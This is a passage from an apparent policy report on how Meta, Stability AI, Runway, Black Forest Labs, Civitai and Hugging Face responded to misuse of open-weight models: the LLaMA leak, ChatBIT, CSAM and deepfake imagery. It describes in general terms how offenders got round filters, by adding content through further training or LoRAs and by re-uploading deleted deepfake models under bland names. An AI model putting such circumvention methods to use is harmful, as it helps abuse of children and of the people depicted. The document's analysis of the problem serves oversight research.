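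Meta also began sending takedown requests. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, published a staff message about Meta's request to remove one user's LLaMA repository as an unauthorised distribution of its property. The repository went offline, and Delangue warned users not to upload the weights. Vice places the repository on GitHub, but it may have been on Hugging Face, since Delangue published the message.

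On 20 March 2023, a contractor, OpSec Online, wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf, claiming copyright in LLaMA (Meta, 2023). OpSec asked GitHub to cut off access to a repository called llama-dl and take action against the account holder. It also alleged that most of the repository's forks (copies made by other users under their own accounts) infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

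One letter covered 403 repositories because GitHub records which repository each fork came from. On Hugging Face, where most uploaders do not name a parent model, a developer would have to find many of the copies itself. The letter also shows that a company can get material removed without going to court, even though it was then unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

The number of repositories is weak evidence of how much harder it became to get LLaMA. The notice accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property, so llama-dl may have contained a tool for fetching the weights instead of the weights themselves. Removing it would have inconvenienced newcomers, but the BitTorrent link and copies on private computers didn't depend on GitHub. On 6 June the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,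 about the model's "unrestrained availability". They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of the release and how it was changing its practices as a result (Hawley, 2023). They were worried about potential spam, fraud, malware and harassment. The leak breached Meta's access rules but was not evidence that anyone had used the model to cause harm.

### Llama 2 and the reasons for opening it

In July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 to the public. Anyone could request a download, and businesses could use the model commercially, although a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Access was much less restricted than it had been for the first model, but Meta added an acceptable use policy to the licence that listed forbidden uses.

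In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that October, Meta (2023) said it believed in open innovation and wanted users to act responsibly, but did not want to place "undue restrictions" on them. Staff, contractors and outside firms had attacked the model for Meta before release, and the company described their findings on help with weapons as marginal and mitigated. It also cited a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking convention, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies. The exercise took place in August, too late to change the weights that people had downloaded in July.

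The UK government had asked companies about "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse". Meta answered only "See response above", referring to its previous answer, on reporting flaws. In that answer, Meta described ways for outsiders to contact it and said that staff reviewed complaints about its own chatbots. It did not mention looking for misuse of downloaded copies.

Meta left much of the work of prevention to the developers who built on Llama 2. It published a *Responsible Use Guide* for them, which New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) criticised for placing "a huge amount of trust" in developers while giving them too little specific guidance. The guide encouraged them to let users report problems and to have a team ready to respond. A conscientious company might do both, but the advice would not stop someone who wanted to misuse the model.

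The leak does not appear to have made Meta more cautious about access. In March Meta defended its practice of approving researchers individually, but by July it had dropped the practice and opened Llama 2. The leak may have contributed to this decision, since individual approval had failed to keep the first model private, which left Meta with less to lose by ending it, and the hundreds of copies on GitHub showed demand for the model. But Meta did not give the leak as a reason in its summit statement. New America reports two other reasons: small organisations could not afford to train such models, and if more of them tried, the industry's carbon emissions would rise.

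### ChatBIT

On 1 November 2024 Reuters published the investigation *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The reporters had reviewed a June paper by six Chinese researchers at three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model on military dialogues to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. They hoped it would later help with strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

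Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company wrote that they had used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare, and another that described using Llama to process data for the police. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, called the findings the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open-weight language models for military purposes.

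It is unclear how useful ChatBIT was. The researchers claimed that it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether the military had put the tool into service. Reuters could not confirm its abilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that the team had used only 100,000 dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (pieces of text) used to train most models. She may have been right to doubt ChatBIT's quality, but the comparison is misleading because Meta had already done the expensive initial training, and adapting a model takes far less data than training one from scratch.

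Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as weapons development and activities covered by US defence export controls.

The reports don't make clear which model the researchers used, and therefore which terms they broke. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the original LLaMA. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it "Llama-13B", which could mean either. The military ban applied if the researchers used Llama 2. The original LLaMA required Meta's approval and was licensed only for noncommercial research. If they used that model, they may have worked from a leaked copy,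 which would directly connect their work to the leak.

The paper had been available for at least four months when Reuters wrote about it, and it named Llama as the base model. Meta could have found it by having someone who reads Chinese search new research papers for the names of its models. Reuters does not report whether Meta already knew about the paper. This kind of monitoring is cheap, but it catches only people who publish what they have done.

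Reuters reported no lawsuit, licence termination or takedown request in response, and wrote that Meta had "limited ways" of enforcing its terms because the models were public. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* allows the company to end the licence of anyone who breaches its terms, but a military laboratory in China could ignore the termination and keep using its copy. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar", given how closely its best AI scientists worked with American ones.

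### Llama for US national security

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security. In the announcement, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) argued that responsible use of open models strengthened global security and America's position in the AI race. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received similar access.

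Gizmodo presented the announcement as a response to the embarrassment over ChatBIT and noted that it departed from Meta's use policy. The timing makes that explanation plausible, but according to Engadget, Oracle was already building on Llama to help technicians diagnose aircraft faults, and Amazon and Microsoft were hosting the models on secure servers for governments. Companies rarely arrange such projects in three days, so Meta had probably started the work before the Reuters report. The report may still have affected when Meta announced the projects, or how strongly it emphasised patriotism.

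Meta relaxed its rules for the United States and some of its allies and left them unchanged for the PLA. Whether military use was allowed now depended on the user, which made the policy harder to describe as open. Clegg's post used the phrase "open source" 13 times, although the Linux Foundation's definition requires that anyone be able to reuse and improve a model (Fortune, 2024). A developer that bans certain users has legal grounds to act against them, but it can't honestly claim to have released the model to everyone.

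### Reporting and enforcing violations

Llama's terms give outsiders an address for reporting misuse, although Meta's safety frameworks do not. In its 2023 summit statement, Meta listed four channels for Llama 2: a GitHub page for faults in the model, a form for risky outputs, a page for security flaws, and an email address for breaches of the use policy and unlicensed use. In the Llama 4 policy, Meta still asks people to report violations. Anyone who read the ChatBIT paper in June 2024 could have sent it to Meta.

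It is much less clear what Meta does with the reports it receives. Meta earned neither of the two points for enforcement in the 2025 transparency index, although Stanford CRFM would have awarded both if the company had said that it does not enforce its use policy. There appears to be no public count of reports, terminated licences or lawsuits over Llama, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta actively enforces the policy or leaves reports unread.

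Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that the company cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model unless someone publishes them or sends them to Meta, a limit that Meta does not state plainly in its safety frameworks. According to the same page, researchers and government agencies whose plans the use policy forbids can write to Meta, which considers each request separately. The policy bars an electricity company from using Llama to manage a city's grid, for example. It probably prevents some uses of this kind by organisations that employ lawyers and read the terms.

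One case of enforcement after 2023 has become public, though the evidence is thin. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of a Reddit post from May 2026, a firm representing Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that makes uncensored models. The project then removed every Llama derivative from the repositories it controlled. Techyon does not report which terms the notice cited. The notice could have concerned the removal of safeguards or a simpler requirement, such as attribution. According to the FAQ, anyone who distributes a Llama derivative must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". Meta can check both from a public page.

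The notice evidently worked against the project that received it. But Llama is the basis of about half of the uncensored uploads derived from Western models, and nothing in the Techyon account suggests that other people's copies disappeared. The project responded by copying its software repository to a German site and working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider, which will make the next notice less effective if it succeeds.

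Meta's known enforcement has depended more on whom it could reach than on how serious the misuse was. The Heretic notice and the 2023 GitHub notice both went to people who were distributing files publicly and could lose an account, while the PLA researchers had no such account to lose.

### The terms of later releases

Meta has changed its licences several times since the leak, but not in the way one would expect if it were responding to misuse.

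| Release | Who could get the weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | People Meta approved individually | Noncommercial research only |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Anyone who requested them | Commercial use allowed, with a use policy |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | The public | Use policy; no rights to the multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | The public | Use policy, with the same EU exclusion |
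| Muse Spark, 2026 | Nobody outside Meta | Hosted access only |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | The public | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | The public | Muse Model License, with limited commercial terms |

The EU exclusion, which covers models that handle images as well as text, is the clearest tightening of the Llama terms. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is dated 25 September, five weeks before Reuters published its report on ChatBIT, so the exclusion cannot have been a response to that report. It also restricts users by where they are based, regardless of how they intend to use the model. Llama 4, the first new generation after the report, was still open. In July 2025 the Singapore research institute RSIS (2025) still described enforcing Llama's military ban as a challenge.

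Meta restricted access far more in 2026, when it kept the weights of Muse Spark private. *Life After Llama* describes this as a move away from the company's open-weight strategy. The change came about 17 months after the ChatBIT report, and Meta resumed publishing weights that August with Muse Glimmer. Fortune (2026) suggested that the company wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In his essay on the return to open weights, Zuckerberg complained of the disadvantages American developers face against Chinese rivals.

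Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence lacks the Llama restriction that mattered most in 2024, the ban on military use. If PLA researchers built a successor to ChatBIT on Muse Glimmer, Meta could not object on that ground.

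## Stable Diffusion and FLUX: image developers' responses to abusive imagery

In November 2022, Stability AI, the London company that develops the image generator Stable Diffusion, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0. Its founder said this was to protect children. But people who make sexual images of children kept using version 1.5, which another company had published a month earlier. Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, also filters its training data, and it says it sends takedown requests to businesses that misuse its models.

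### The makers of version 1.5

Several organisations helped make Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it was unclear who should withdraw it if something went wrong. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, describes their roles. The start-up Runway released the model in October 2022, building on earlier work with a research group at LMU Munich. Stability AI supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of billions of online pictures and their captions, which Stability AI and Hugging Face had helped fund.

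Stability AI once tried to have version 1.5 taken down for a reason unrelated to abuse. Hugging Face employee julien-c recorded in *Legal issue(s)* that the company had called the publication a leak of its intellectual property and asked the hub to remove it. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and the model stayed up. The company has since stressed, correctly, that it did not release version 1.5, although it had briefly claimed the right to have the model removed.

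### The filter in version 2.0

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced that the company had trained the new version on a subset of LAION-5B and used LAION's detector to remove adult content. The company gave no reason there, but its founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote on Discord, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that he saw only two solutions, removing images of children or removing sexual images.

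His argument rests on image generators' ability to combine things they have learned separately. Thorn explains that a model trained on adult pornography and on ordinary pictures of children can combine the two into abusive imagery, even if its training data contained none. Removing either kind of picture from the training data makes this much harder.

The filter looks more like a precaution than a response to misuse that Stability AI had found. Fortune (2022) described it as one of several changes that addressed criticism of earlier versions, so complaints probably played a part. But Mostaque's argument was about what an open model could do, and he cited no cases of misuse. In June 2023, seven months after Stability AI introduced the filter, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published evidence that offenders were using version 1.5.

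Many users objected. Some accused Stability AI of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. One of its moderators argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting particular subjects. Users also complained about a change unrelated to sexual content. They could no longer imitate certain artists by name, which Mostaque attributed to a change in the part of the system that interprets text.

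Mostaque replied that none of the critics could explain why a public model should include both children and sexual images. He also said users could train the model further on whatever they wanted, because adding content to a model is much easier than removing it. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that people could top as they liked. The option of further training reassured people who wanted adult images, but it also limits how well the filter protects children. Someone who wants to make abuse images has to find training pictures and train the model further, or find a derivative whose maker has already done so.

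### The looser filter in version 2.1

Stability AI relaxed the filter within weeks. The company wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters." The original filter had mistaken many ordinary pictures for sexual ones, which left far fewer people in the training data and made it harder to generate good images of people. Stability AI said the new setting still removed adult content but made fewer of these mistakes.

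The technical documentation shows the size of the change. LAION's detector scores each picture, with higher scores for those more likely to be unsafe. A page for one of the version 2 models in Microsoft's catalogue gives the cut-off as 0.1 and calls it conservative. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives a cut-off of 0.98 for the 220,000 extra training steps that turned version 2.0 into 2.1. Stability AI would therefore have excluded a picture that scored 0.5 when it trained version 2.0, but allowed it in the extra training.

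Stability AI changed the model in response to feedback about picture quality. A cut-off of 0.98 removes only the pictures that the detector is almost certain are sexual. Some sexual images probably got through, and the model learned from them alongside pictures of children, the combination that Mostaque had warned against. The effect is uncertain because the cut-off doesn't show how many such pictures there were, and Stability AI's announcement includes no test of whether version 2.1 made abusive images easier to produce.

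### Abuse images in the training data

Researchers had assumed that image generators produced abusive pictures of children only by combining innocent pictures with adult ones. In December 2023, Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, showed that LAION-5B also included real abuse images. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

Thiel, the Stanford Internet Observatory's chief technologist, searched for abuse images without having to look at them. The team mainly used software that reduces each image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images, according to the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Other software searched for similar pictures that were not yet on any list, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.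 The search found many hundreds of known abuse images. In *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, O'Brien and Hadero (2023) report a total of more than 3,200 suspected images in an index of about 5.8 billion, or roughly one in 1.8 million.

It is unclear how much such a small share affected the models. According to the study, as quoted by 404 Media, the images do not necessarily have a drastic influence beyond the model's ability to combine children with sexual activity. The researchers thought the images probably had some influence, and they were especially concerned about repeated images of the same victims. If models produce abuse imagery mainly by combining the two concepts, deleting the abuse images is necessary for the victims' sake but won't stop a model from producing new ones. Stability AI's decision to remove adult content as well, made before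 the discovery, was therefore sensible.

Version 2.0 also used LAION-5B. The adult-content filter may have caught most of the abuse images, but Stability AI did not say in its release post whether it had checked the data against lists of known abuse images. Developers could have found problems in LAION's data earlier. O'Brien and Hadero report that Google built its Imagen model on a LAION dataset and decided in 2022 not to make the model public, after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the dataset.

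LAION took its datasets offline as soon as it heard about the findings. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But the takedown did not remove every copy. Thorn found what appeared to be the original dataset in another user's Hugging Face account, and Hugging Face disabled access after Thorn reported it.

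Cleaning the dataset had no effect on models already trained on it. A Forbes article reproduced in the AI Incident Database reports that the Stanford study called for withdrawing models built on version 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards. Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that legitimate platforms could stop offering them for download. But Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of version 1.5, "We can't take that back," explaining that many people already had it on their machines. Stability AI responded that it hosted only filtered versions.

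### Runway's removal of version 1.5

Version 1.5 stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page for another eight months. In summer 2024, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Willner asked the companies involved why people could still download it. They describe the replies in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). A Hugging Face spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company did not tolerate child abuse material and encouraged people to use a safer version of Stable Diffusion. Runway did not reply.

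Runway removed the model on 29 August, within days of Harris's enquiry. It told reporters that the removal was a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down.

Runway's explanation may be true, but the timing makes it hard to believe that the questions had no effect. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, found that version 1.5 was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face in the preceding month, with more than 6 million downloads. Runway did not say that it was acting on misuse, although the first public evidence that offenders were using the model was by then 14 months old.

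Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models, continued to offer version 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. A spokesperson told Harris and Willner that Civitai did not know what data Runway had used, and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn and Stanford had already published such evidence the year before. Civitai and Hugging Face had also helped write a paper with Thorn on preventing this kind of abuse. Thorn cites that paper for the view that platforms should temporarily withdraw any model able to produce abuse images until someone adds protections.

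### Copies of version 1.5

Copies remained on Hugging Face. When people looked for the missing page, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told them, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, to use another one. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by flishh, labels one replacement as a mirror of Runway's page. ZXC172's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* offers a copy for testing old software and links to a third copy, from the Comfy-Org account, that is "hash-identical" to Runway's file.

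A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Users value a matching hash as assurance that nobody has tampered with the model. A hub could also use hashes to find every exact copy of a model it wanted to remove. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, suggested in 2023 that companies track misused models by hash, as they already did with abuse images, and said that nobody was doing so. The method would miss many copies, however, because changes such as storing a model at lower precision produce a different hash. The Comfy-Org account also holds a lower-precision version of the model.

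The law may not require hubs to remove these copies either. Mai and colleagues explain that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime in England and Wales to create, possess or distribute a program made with the intention of producing child abuse images, but does not cover programs that are merely capable of producing them. A derivative trained for abuse would fall under the Act, but a general-purpose model such as version 1.5 probably would not.

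### Whether users moved to the filtered versions

Many users stayed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Stability AI released version 2.0. Almost two years later, version 1.5 still had 6 million monthly downloads. That figure counts requests rather than people, but it shows that a lot of software still depended on the older version.

Offenders also kept using version 1.5. In November 2024, Thorn reported that models based on it and trained further on adult material were still the most popular way to make abuse images in dark-web communities dedicated to child abuse. Thorn published this less than three months after Runway's removal and did not compare use before and after, so the finding can't show whether the removal had any effect. It is better evidence about the filter in version 2.0, because that version had been available for two years and had not drawn offenders away from version 1.5.

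Thorn found that photorealistic AI-generated images made up about 1% of the abuse files it sampled in these communities, a share that stayed roughly stable between its first analysis in June 2023 and a later update. Over the same period, the proportion of the AI-generated images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% to 82.8%.

Better derivatives probably account for some of the improvement, since version 1.5 itself never changed. People can adapt an image model with a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts some of its weights. Mai and colleagues note that a person can train a LoRA on a few pictures with consumer hardware and share it separately from the model. An old model can therefore keep improving at a particular task long after its developer stops working on it.

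Thorn doubts that cleaner training data would have been enough even for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because hobbyists made most of the derivatives that offenders prefer and would have had to follow the same rules as the original developers. Thorn still considers filtering essential.

Offenders stayed with version 1.5, which offers some indirect support for filtering. If restoring the missing content to version 2.0 had been easy and worked well, they would have had less reason to keep using an older model. But they may also have stayed because version 1.5 already had many derivatives and version 2.0 was at first worse at drawing people of any kind.

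### Black Forest Labs' commitments

Some of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion later joined Black Forest Labs. Robin Rombach led work on the original model and was developing new ones at Stability AI when version 2.0 came out. He and Patrick Esser, who had worked on the original at Runway, co-wrote the technical report on FLUX.1 Kontext with other researchers.

Black Forest Labs published the weights of FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] in 2025. The model has 12 billion parameters and edits existing pictures according to written instructions. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, it can run on consumer hardware. The larger FLUX.2 [dev], which both generates and edits pictures, followed on 25 November 2025, according to Black Forest Labs' code page, *FLUX.2*. An open-weight editing model could be abused because users can give it photographs of real people.

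In the models' cards, the company describes what it does about misuse. Unsloth, which republishes models, provides the full text of both cards in Unsloth's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* and Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*. The table compares the commitments that apply after release.

| Subject | FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | FLUX.2 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | "We are monitoring for patterns of violative use after release" | The same words |
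| Takedowns | No mention | "issue and escalate takedown requests to websites, services, or businesses that misuse our models" |
| Bans | "may ban developers who we detect intentionally and repeatedly violate our policies" through the company's API | The same, but for "users or developers" |
| Child protection | A "reporting relationship" with bodies that include the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation | The same |
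| Checks on businesses | "may approach known deployers" at random to confirm that they use filters or manual review | The same |
| Reports from the public | A dedicated email address | The same |

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British nonprofit that collects reports of child abuse images, and the National Center is its closest American counterpart. US law requires platforms that become aware of abuse images to report them to the National Center, so part of this relationship is legally required for any company that hosts an image service in the US.

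The takedown clause goes further than anything in the frameworks and licences of Meta, Z.ai, NVIDIA and the other developers discussed earlier. Black Forest Labs presents this as current practice, writing that it "continue[s]" to send the requests, but describes no specific case. The clause is missing from the Kontext card, which suggests that the company either started sending requests or decided to mention them between the two releases.

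Neither card gives the number of takedown requests, successful removals or bans, and nor does Black Forest Labs' longer account of its safety work, *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many requests the company has sent or whether anyone complied. The company says in the same account that it monitors its hosted services and "the open developer community", but it doesn't explain what it looks for or how many people do the work.

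### Who the takedown requests can reach

Takedown requests are best suited to commercial "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones, because these sites have web hosts and payment companies that a developer could contact. Mai and colleagues cite an estimate that the sites receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Harris and Willner note that many of the sites use open-source image generators, that anyone can find the sites through Google, and that customers can pay by credit card.

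The developer would first have to work out that a site was using its model, which the site has no reason to reveal. Asking the owner to stop may also achieve little. Mai and colleagues warn that these services profit from the abuse, so notifying them "invites evasion rather than remediation". Black Forest Labs says it escalates its requests. It doesn't specify how, but this could mean going to the web host or the payment company.

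The requests can't reach someone who runs FLUX at home and shares the results privately, as the offenders in Thorn's study did with Stable Diffusion. Bans apply only to customers of Black Forest Labs' own API. It is unclear whether "websites" includes hubs that host abusive derivatives. According to its 2026 account, the company relies on Hugging Face and Civitai to moderate those derivatives.

The official page for the weights, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, is gated, so users must consent to the company's conditions before they can download the model there. Unsloth offers the same unmodified weights under the same licence without the gate, although its page still includes the model card's statement that users must consent to those conditions to access the model on Hugging Face.

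When Black Forest Labs released Kontext, it tightened the non-commercial licence for its FLUX.1 [dev] models to require users to run content filters or review the results manually. This gives it grounds to act against a business that does neither. But it released the two smallest FLUX.2 models, both called [klein] 4B, under Apache 2.0, which has no such rule. If a website misused one of them, Black Forest Labs would have to rely on the law or the website's host.

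### How Black Forest Labs tested FLUX.2

Before releasing its models, Black Forest Labs also tries to limit what they can do. It says it filtered sexual images out of the training data for Kontext and FLUX.2. For Kontext, it worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images from the data used in the later stages of training. For FLUX.2, it extended this check to the much larger dataset used at the start of training, the stage when the LAION images had entered Stable Diffusion. The company then trained the models further to suppress sexual content and hired the safety firm Cinder to test them.

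Cinder's staff tried nearly 4,000 prompts on the five FLUX.2 models and on rival open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. People then judged whether each result might be an abuse image or a sexual image of an identifiable person. Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the other popular models. The further training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The [klein] models, which the company expected people to run on their own computers most often, performed best.

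These results are useful and more detailed than anything Stability AI published with Stable Diffusion 2.0 or 2.1. But Black Forest Labs only compares its models with the worst performer and with their own earlier versions, so a reader cannot calculate how often a released FLUX.2 model produced a prohibited image.

The tests also left out the method that offenders have used most. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", such as further training or LoRAs. It expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing power. This may be right, but the popular tools for making abuse images with Stable Diffusion were derivatives, and the company has no comparable measurement for derivatives of FLUX.2. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, OpenAI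 retrained it as an attacker might.

Independent researchers would struggle to fill the gap. Mai and colleagues report that the United States has no legal exemption for testing whether a model can produce child abuse images. The 2026 Act created one for approved organisations in England and Wales, but the exemption was not yet in operation when they wrote.

### Changing the next model and policing the current one

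There is more public evidence of what developers changed in their next models than of how they police current ones. The cut-offs Stability AI used for versions 2.0 and 2.1 are public, and Black Forest Labs has published outside test results. Outsiders could confirm only one act of policing, Runway's removal of version 1.5, because the page disappeared. Black Forest Labs' takedown requests may be more frequent and more effective, but the only evidence for them is the company's own statement.

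There is no evidence that either approach reduced the number of abusive images. Cinder tested how FLUX.2 responds to prompts, not how people use it. Thorn's study comes closest to measuring real use, and it suggests that a safer new model does little while offenders are satisfied with an older one. Filtering could matter more as newer models improve, because offenders who want better images than Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce will have to start from a model whose developer may have filtered out sexual content.

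Stability AI could not have solved the problem of abusive imagery by improving Stable Diffusion 2.0 alone, because version 1.5 was already public and Runway controlled its official page. Runway could have removed that page in June 2023, when Thorn and Stanford published their findings, but it kept offering the model for another 14 months. The model would still have circulated after a removal, but newcomers would have had to look for a copy elsewhere.

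## Civitai and Hugging Face: what happened when platforms removed deepfake models

Black Forest Labs relies on Hugging Face and Civitai to moderate abusive derivatives of its FLUX models. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. Researchers have since traced thousands of copies of harmful models from one hub to another, but they haven't shown whether deleting the originals reduced abuse.

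### How a small file adds a person's likeness

An image generator can draw realistic people, but it usually can't draw a particular person unless its training data included many labelled pictures of them. Some people add this ability with small files called LoRAs. The maker trains a LoRA on pictures of one person and often ties that person's appearance to a particular word. When a user loads the LoRA with a compatible model and includes that word in a request, the model draws the person in the scene the request describes.

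The LoRA contributes the likeness, and the main model almost everything else, including any sexual content. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* examined LoRAs of female celebrities, most of which were labeled in their file names or descriptions for use with pornographic image generators such as BigLust. Without such a label, a LoRA of the same celebrity would look harmless, and people could use it for satire as easily as for pornography. This makes it hard to write rules about the files.

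*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a loophole in Civitai's earlier policy, which dealt mainly with what visitors could see on the site. An uploader could offer a LoRA that others used for sexual deepfakes as long as the sample pictures on its page weren't explicit. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse imagery and was removing about five to ten models a month. But *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 221,304 files on Civitai, flagged 33,804 of them (15%) as add-ons tailored to replicate real people.

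### Payment companies and Civitai's ban

Civitai tightened its rules in two steps, both under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes the first, in April 2025, when Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people earning money from content featuring real people, and made that content harder to find.

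Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card payment processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The company told users that it would stop taking credit cards on Friday 23 May, after which they would be unable to start new memberships or buy Buzz, the currency they spent on generating images on the site.

Civitai took the second step on 22 May, when its *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people. The company called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to finish the removal within the week. The ban covered even innocent content, such as fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. Under a blanket rule, moderators don't have to guess what a LoRA is for, but the rule also bans satire and tributes.

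Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The Take It Down Act did not require the ban. As Mai and colleagues explain, it criminalizes distributing intimate images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request, but it doesn't prohibit the models that produce them. The only deadline Civitai gave came from its prospective payment partners.

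404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that payment companies also influenced the hub Tensor.Art, which "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models. This pressure works only on sites that need to take payments. A model developer that asks a hub for a takedown has no comparable leverage.

### Thousands of copies on Hugging Face

Users began saving models before the ban. They organised on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors would force it to change its rules, and worked faster after it announced the ban. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom shared a program that uploaded Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches.

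The archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. They also built a separate website, where a visitor could enter a deleted model's old name, address or hash and get a link to the copy. The reporter found the copies through this site, using a list of deleted models from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

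The copies amounted to about a tenth of the deleted models. More may have survived, because people may have kept others on private computers or shared them in places the archive site didn't cover. The reporter also may not have checked every model on the list. Still, the re-uploads fell far short of replacing Civitai's collection, at least in public and in the first two months.

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media. More than a week later the models were still up, and Transformer sent the company links to the ones it had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some but left others. It had not banned the prolific uploaders, one of whom mentioned the Civitai archive in their profile. A spokesperson said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not say whether the company was looking for the models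 itself.

At least one deepfake model was on Hugging Face well before Civitai's ban, so the ban does not explain all the deepfake models there. That model made sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress and had been on the site for almost five months.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the model of the actress was gone. Most of the uploaders Transformer had identified in 2025 apparently still had accounts, although Hugging Face or the users themselves had removed some or all of their content. The site still hosted many similar tools. One user offered more than a dozen for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress and a senior American judge.

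Hugging Face had therefore acted on particular files when journalists supplied the links, but it had not stopped people from uploading others. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes an earlier case, involving models of political leaders, in which the platform's enforcement had also looked uneven.

### The Monet study

These investigations started from lists of known models or from individual uploaders. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for "Monets", their term for image models that people had tailored for harmful purposes. They count a purpose as harmful if at least one of seven major hubs prohibits or restricts it. The eighth hub, CivArchive, has no content policy.

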